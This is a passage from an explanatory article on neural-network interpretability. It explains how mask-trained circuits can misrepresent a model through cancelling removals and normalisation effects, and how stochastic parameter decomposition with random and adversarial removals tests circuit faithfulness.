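| Layer 1, MLP output 1455 | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions at the last token |

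The first case is the mildest, because the node's activation seems higher for male names than for female ones in both versions. The other two are serious, because anyone who labelled those nodes by studying the circuit would give them functions they don't perform in the model.

The last problem appeared on new prompts. When the two names have opposite genders, a model can find the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when the names have the same gender. After "when leo was at the store, samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". Drori's larger model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly use the first rule.

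Drori trained the mask on this model 100 times, with different random starts and data orders, and 77 of the runs met the loss limit of 0.15. Many of the 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had only the second rule. Circuits that meet the same loss limit can therefore give almost completely different predictions of what the model will do next.

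The whole model did eight points worse on same-gender prompts, so it may use the second rule a little, and the masks may have isolated that existing computation rather than created a new one. The circuit would still mispredict the model's output on most same-gender prompts. Including such prompts in mask training would rule out this particular circuit, but a researcher would have to think of the wrong rule before knowing to include them.

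Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by finding the 20 nodes whose removal most damages the whole model and counting how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all text and may only keep the model's internal numbers in their normal range, so Drori doubts that this is the right measure.

### Removals that cancel one another

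A mask can produce a wrong rule like this by removing parts whose effects cancel. Suppose three parts of a model affect its score in the two-name task, and the model answers "her" if the total is positive and "him" if it is negative. Part P adds 3 if the first name is female and subtracts 3 if it is male. Part Q does the same for the second name. Part R does the reverse of Q, so the two cancel.

| First name, second name | P | Q | R | Whole model | R alone |
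|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, male | +3 | −3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Male, female | −3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Female, female | +3 | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Male, male | −3 | −3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |

P and Q cancel exactly on the first two rows, so a mask that removes both leaves the total unchanged and R alone looks like a perfect circuit on those rows. However, R picks the opposite of the second name's gender, while the whole model picks the first name's gender, so R is always wrong on the last two rows.

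Training a mask only on opposite-gender prompts doesn't favor P over R, since each gives the right total by itself. With thousands of parts to choose from, training can find many such combinations. A penalty on the number of parts kept makes this worse, because it favors combinations that give the right total with fewer parts, whether or not the whole model computes it that way.

### Normalisation that amplifies a weak signal

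Before a transformer computes its output scores, it divides each token's running list of numbers by their typical size. Removing most of the model makes these numbers smaller, so the transformer divides by less and whatever remains comes out larger than it would in the whole model. Drori confirmed that the numbers were smaller before this division in the masked models than in the whole ones.

For example, suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 in the direction that favours the right word, for a total signal of 3, and everything else in the model adds 10 in an unrelated direction. The combined length is √(3² + 10²) = 10.4. If normalisation rescales every list to length 10, the signal becomes 2.9. If the mask keeps two of the ten nodes, for a signal of 0.6, and reduces everything else to 0.5, the length is 0.78 and normalisation raises the signal to 7.7. The circuit then favours the right word more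 than twice as strongly as the whole model does, although its signal before normalisation is only a fifth as large.

Drori tried to prevent this by running the whole model first, saving the numbers its normalisation divides by, and using the same numbers in the circuit. In the example, the signal would then be only about 0.57, so the mask would have to keep more nodes. Circuits did become much larger at the same loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the two-name task in the larger model, but worse in the smaller one, which surprised Drori. This may be because Drori searched for the best settings once for each model and task, then used them in all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could have affected every run. Freezing the normalisation removes one way for an unfaithful circuit to reach a low loss, but these results don't show that it makes circuits faithful.

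### From nodes to single weights

Drori's masks cover nodes, but the same two mechanisms should affect masks over single weights. A weight mask can cut just the connection that would spoil the answer without removing everything else the neuron does, so it has many more ways than a node mask to make removals cancel. Braun and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues would still work if only part of the discarded weights were removed. They did not test this, and Csordás and colleagues always removed a whole set of weights at once.

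The amount a mask removes also matters. When a mask keeps only 1% of a model, normalisation can greatly amplify the signal that remains, whereas deleting 0.05% of Qwen2.5-0.5B probably changes the size of the activations very little. The deletions could still depend on one another. Restoring a random half of them would test this with little compute. If each deletion helps independently, the model should lose roughly half of its gain. If they work only as a set, it could lose nearly all of the gain or even do worse than the unmasked model.

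Drori's results are evidence against the method for finding circuits, but Drori says they are little evidence about whether training sparse models is promising. Some circuits from Gao and colleagues have also passed the kind of test that Drori's circuits failed, such as predicting the unpruned model's mistakes. Drori suggests comparing sparse and dense models again, using a mask-training method that selects for faithfulness, to see whether the sparse models still have smaller circuits.

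Methods without masks can fail in the same way. Cross-layer transcoders are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers using a small number of active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose logic is known. The transcoders can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that matches the model's behaviour but leaves out the steps in between.

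### Removing random and worst-case subsets

Removing the discarded parts in other combinations, or only partly, exposes effects that cancel. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose the proposed circuit is R alone. Let P and Q keep shares $m_P$ and $m_Q$ of their strength, each between 0 and 1. When the first name is female and the second male, the total is

$$3m_P-3m_Q+3.$$

Keeping both parts or removing both gives 3. Removing only P gives 0, and removing only Q gives 6. Testing random values of $m_P$ and $m_Q$ would quickly reveal these differences, and an adversarial search for the most damaging values would lead directly to removing P and keeping Q.

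P alone gives the right total on all four kinds of prompt, but the test would also reject a circuit that contains only P, because removing R and keeping Q would bring the total down to 0. To pass, a circuit has to include all three parts. That seems too strict for someone who only wants to predict answers, but it is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the model, because changing Q changes the total.

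This approach may also remove the need to freeze normalisation, as a developer of the method suggested in a reply to Drori's post. Random removals leave a different amount of the rest of the model active each time, so a circuit can't rely on the rest being inactive.

### Masks over components of the weights

The method comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weight matrices into simpler pieces and then masks the pieces. For example:

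$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece depends on the sum of the two inputs and the second on their difference. For the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (3, 3), the same as the whole matrix, and the second gives (0, 0), so removing any amount of the second piece does not change the output on this input. No mask over the four original weights can isolate the first piece, because it would have to raise two of them from 1 to 1.5.

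Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, learn such pieces by gradient descent. Each piece, called a subcomponent, is the product of a column $u_c$ and a row $v_c^\top$, so it reads one combination of inputs and writes one combination of outputs. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

For every input $x$, small networks predict the importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece, from 0 to 1. Training then draws a mask value at random for each piece and rebuilds the matrix:

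$$m_c=g_c(x)+\bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)r_c,\qquad r_c\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1),\qquad W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top.$$

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. With an importance of 0.8, it keeps between 80% and 100% of its strength, and with an importance of 0 it can have any strength from none to full. The loss penalizes high importance values, differences between the rebuilt model's outputs and the original model's, and any gap between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix.

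Unlike an ordinary soft-mask value, the importance sets only a minimum strength, and the model has to work at every strength above it. The importance also depends on the input, whereas an ordinary mask is the same for all inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on toy models whose correct pieces were known or could be predicted. One model stored five features in two dimensions. They allowed the method 20 pieces, and after training it used five, which pointed in the same directions as the five correct ones and had almost the same lengths. Another model computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method split this model's input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function, although each function was spread over many neurons.

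### A worst-case test on a language model

Random draws are less effective in large models because harmful combinations can be very rare. If the damage occurs only when each of 30 particular parts is on a certain side of half strength, a random draw will cause it about once in a billion tries. Braun and colleagues therefore added an adversary that adjusts the values $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the rebuilt model's output as different as possible from the original's.

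The method split 24 matrices in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 pieces that the model uses. On average, 205 of these matter for any one token. The researchers then looked for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" with two sets of pieces, one from ordinary mask training and the other from training with random and worst-case removals.

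| Pieces kept | All others removed | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed to do most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, ordinary mask training | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150, random and worst-case training | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces seem to explain the prediction very well under ordinary masking, but they fail badly under worst-case removals. Training with random removals but no adversary gave 14 pieces, which failed just as badly. The six pieces do seem to be part of the real computation, since they match the most influential pieces in the two main routes of the larger set. One route carries the information that a princess is female, and the other uses the fact that "lost" often precedes a pronoun. The other pieces also affect the output. Some presumably promote or suppress other words, and an ordinary mask can delete those that favour a wrong answer, which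 would also explain how six pieces can give a more confident prediction than the whole model.

The set of 150 pieces withstood the same attack fairly well, so the attack doesn't break every circuit. A second example includes a check that doesn't rely on an adversary. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. When Braun and colleagues removed the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 from the whole model, this fell to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from a circuit of 158 pieces, along with everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed near 1, which would suggest that those outputs are irrelevant. With worst-case removals outside the circuit instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the whole model.

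### How strict the adversary should be

An adversary free to choose any removals would make some circuits that seem correct fail the test. Suppose 100 inactive circuits share neurons with the active one, and each adds a little noise to the output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The total noise is zero whether all of them are kept or removed, but removing only the negative ones shifts the output by 5. Braun and colleagues would not call these circuits important, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals for every example in a batch. The adversary can then exploit faults that affect many inputs but can't tailor its removals to the noise on one input.

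Even with this restriction, their decomposition withstands only moderate attacks. They used KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original model's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it depends on which removals someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model.

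### Whether the pieces belong to the model

One reason to study weights as they are, according to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, is that learned pieces may reflect the decomposition's training objective more than the model's computation. The same worry applies to learned masks, and the toy experiments include an example. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on importance too high, the method split an output matrix that should work as a single unit into roughly one piece per function. Braun and colleagues later found that much of this splitting disappeared after a change that stopped mask values from going below zero.

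The original language model has a loss of 2.71. Keeping only the pieces marked as important for each token raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The pieces marked as unimportant must therefore still contribute a fair amount to the original model's predictions.

Different random seeds also give different pieces. Braun and colleagues matched each piece from one run to the most similar piece from another and measured how closely they aligned, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average for whole pieces was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained ones but far below 1. They suggest that many different decompositions might be equally faithful. If so, more than one explanation could survive worst-case removals.

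There is also evidence that the pieces reflect something in the model. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. If the pieces were only artifacts of the objective, the model would probably have used the extra ones, as transcoders did in the same comparison.

Edits are a more direct test because they change the original model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, learn pieces only for chosen inputs and use one large piece for everything else. They extracted the part of the four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. They report that the circuits are reproducible. In a 12-layer model, they used the pieces to delete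 and rewire memorised sequences, with negligible effects on other text.
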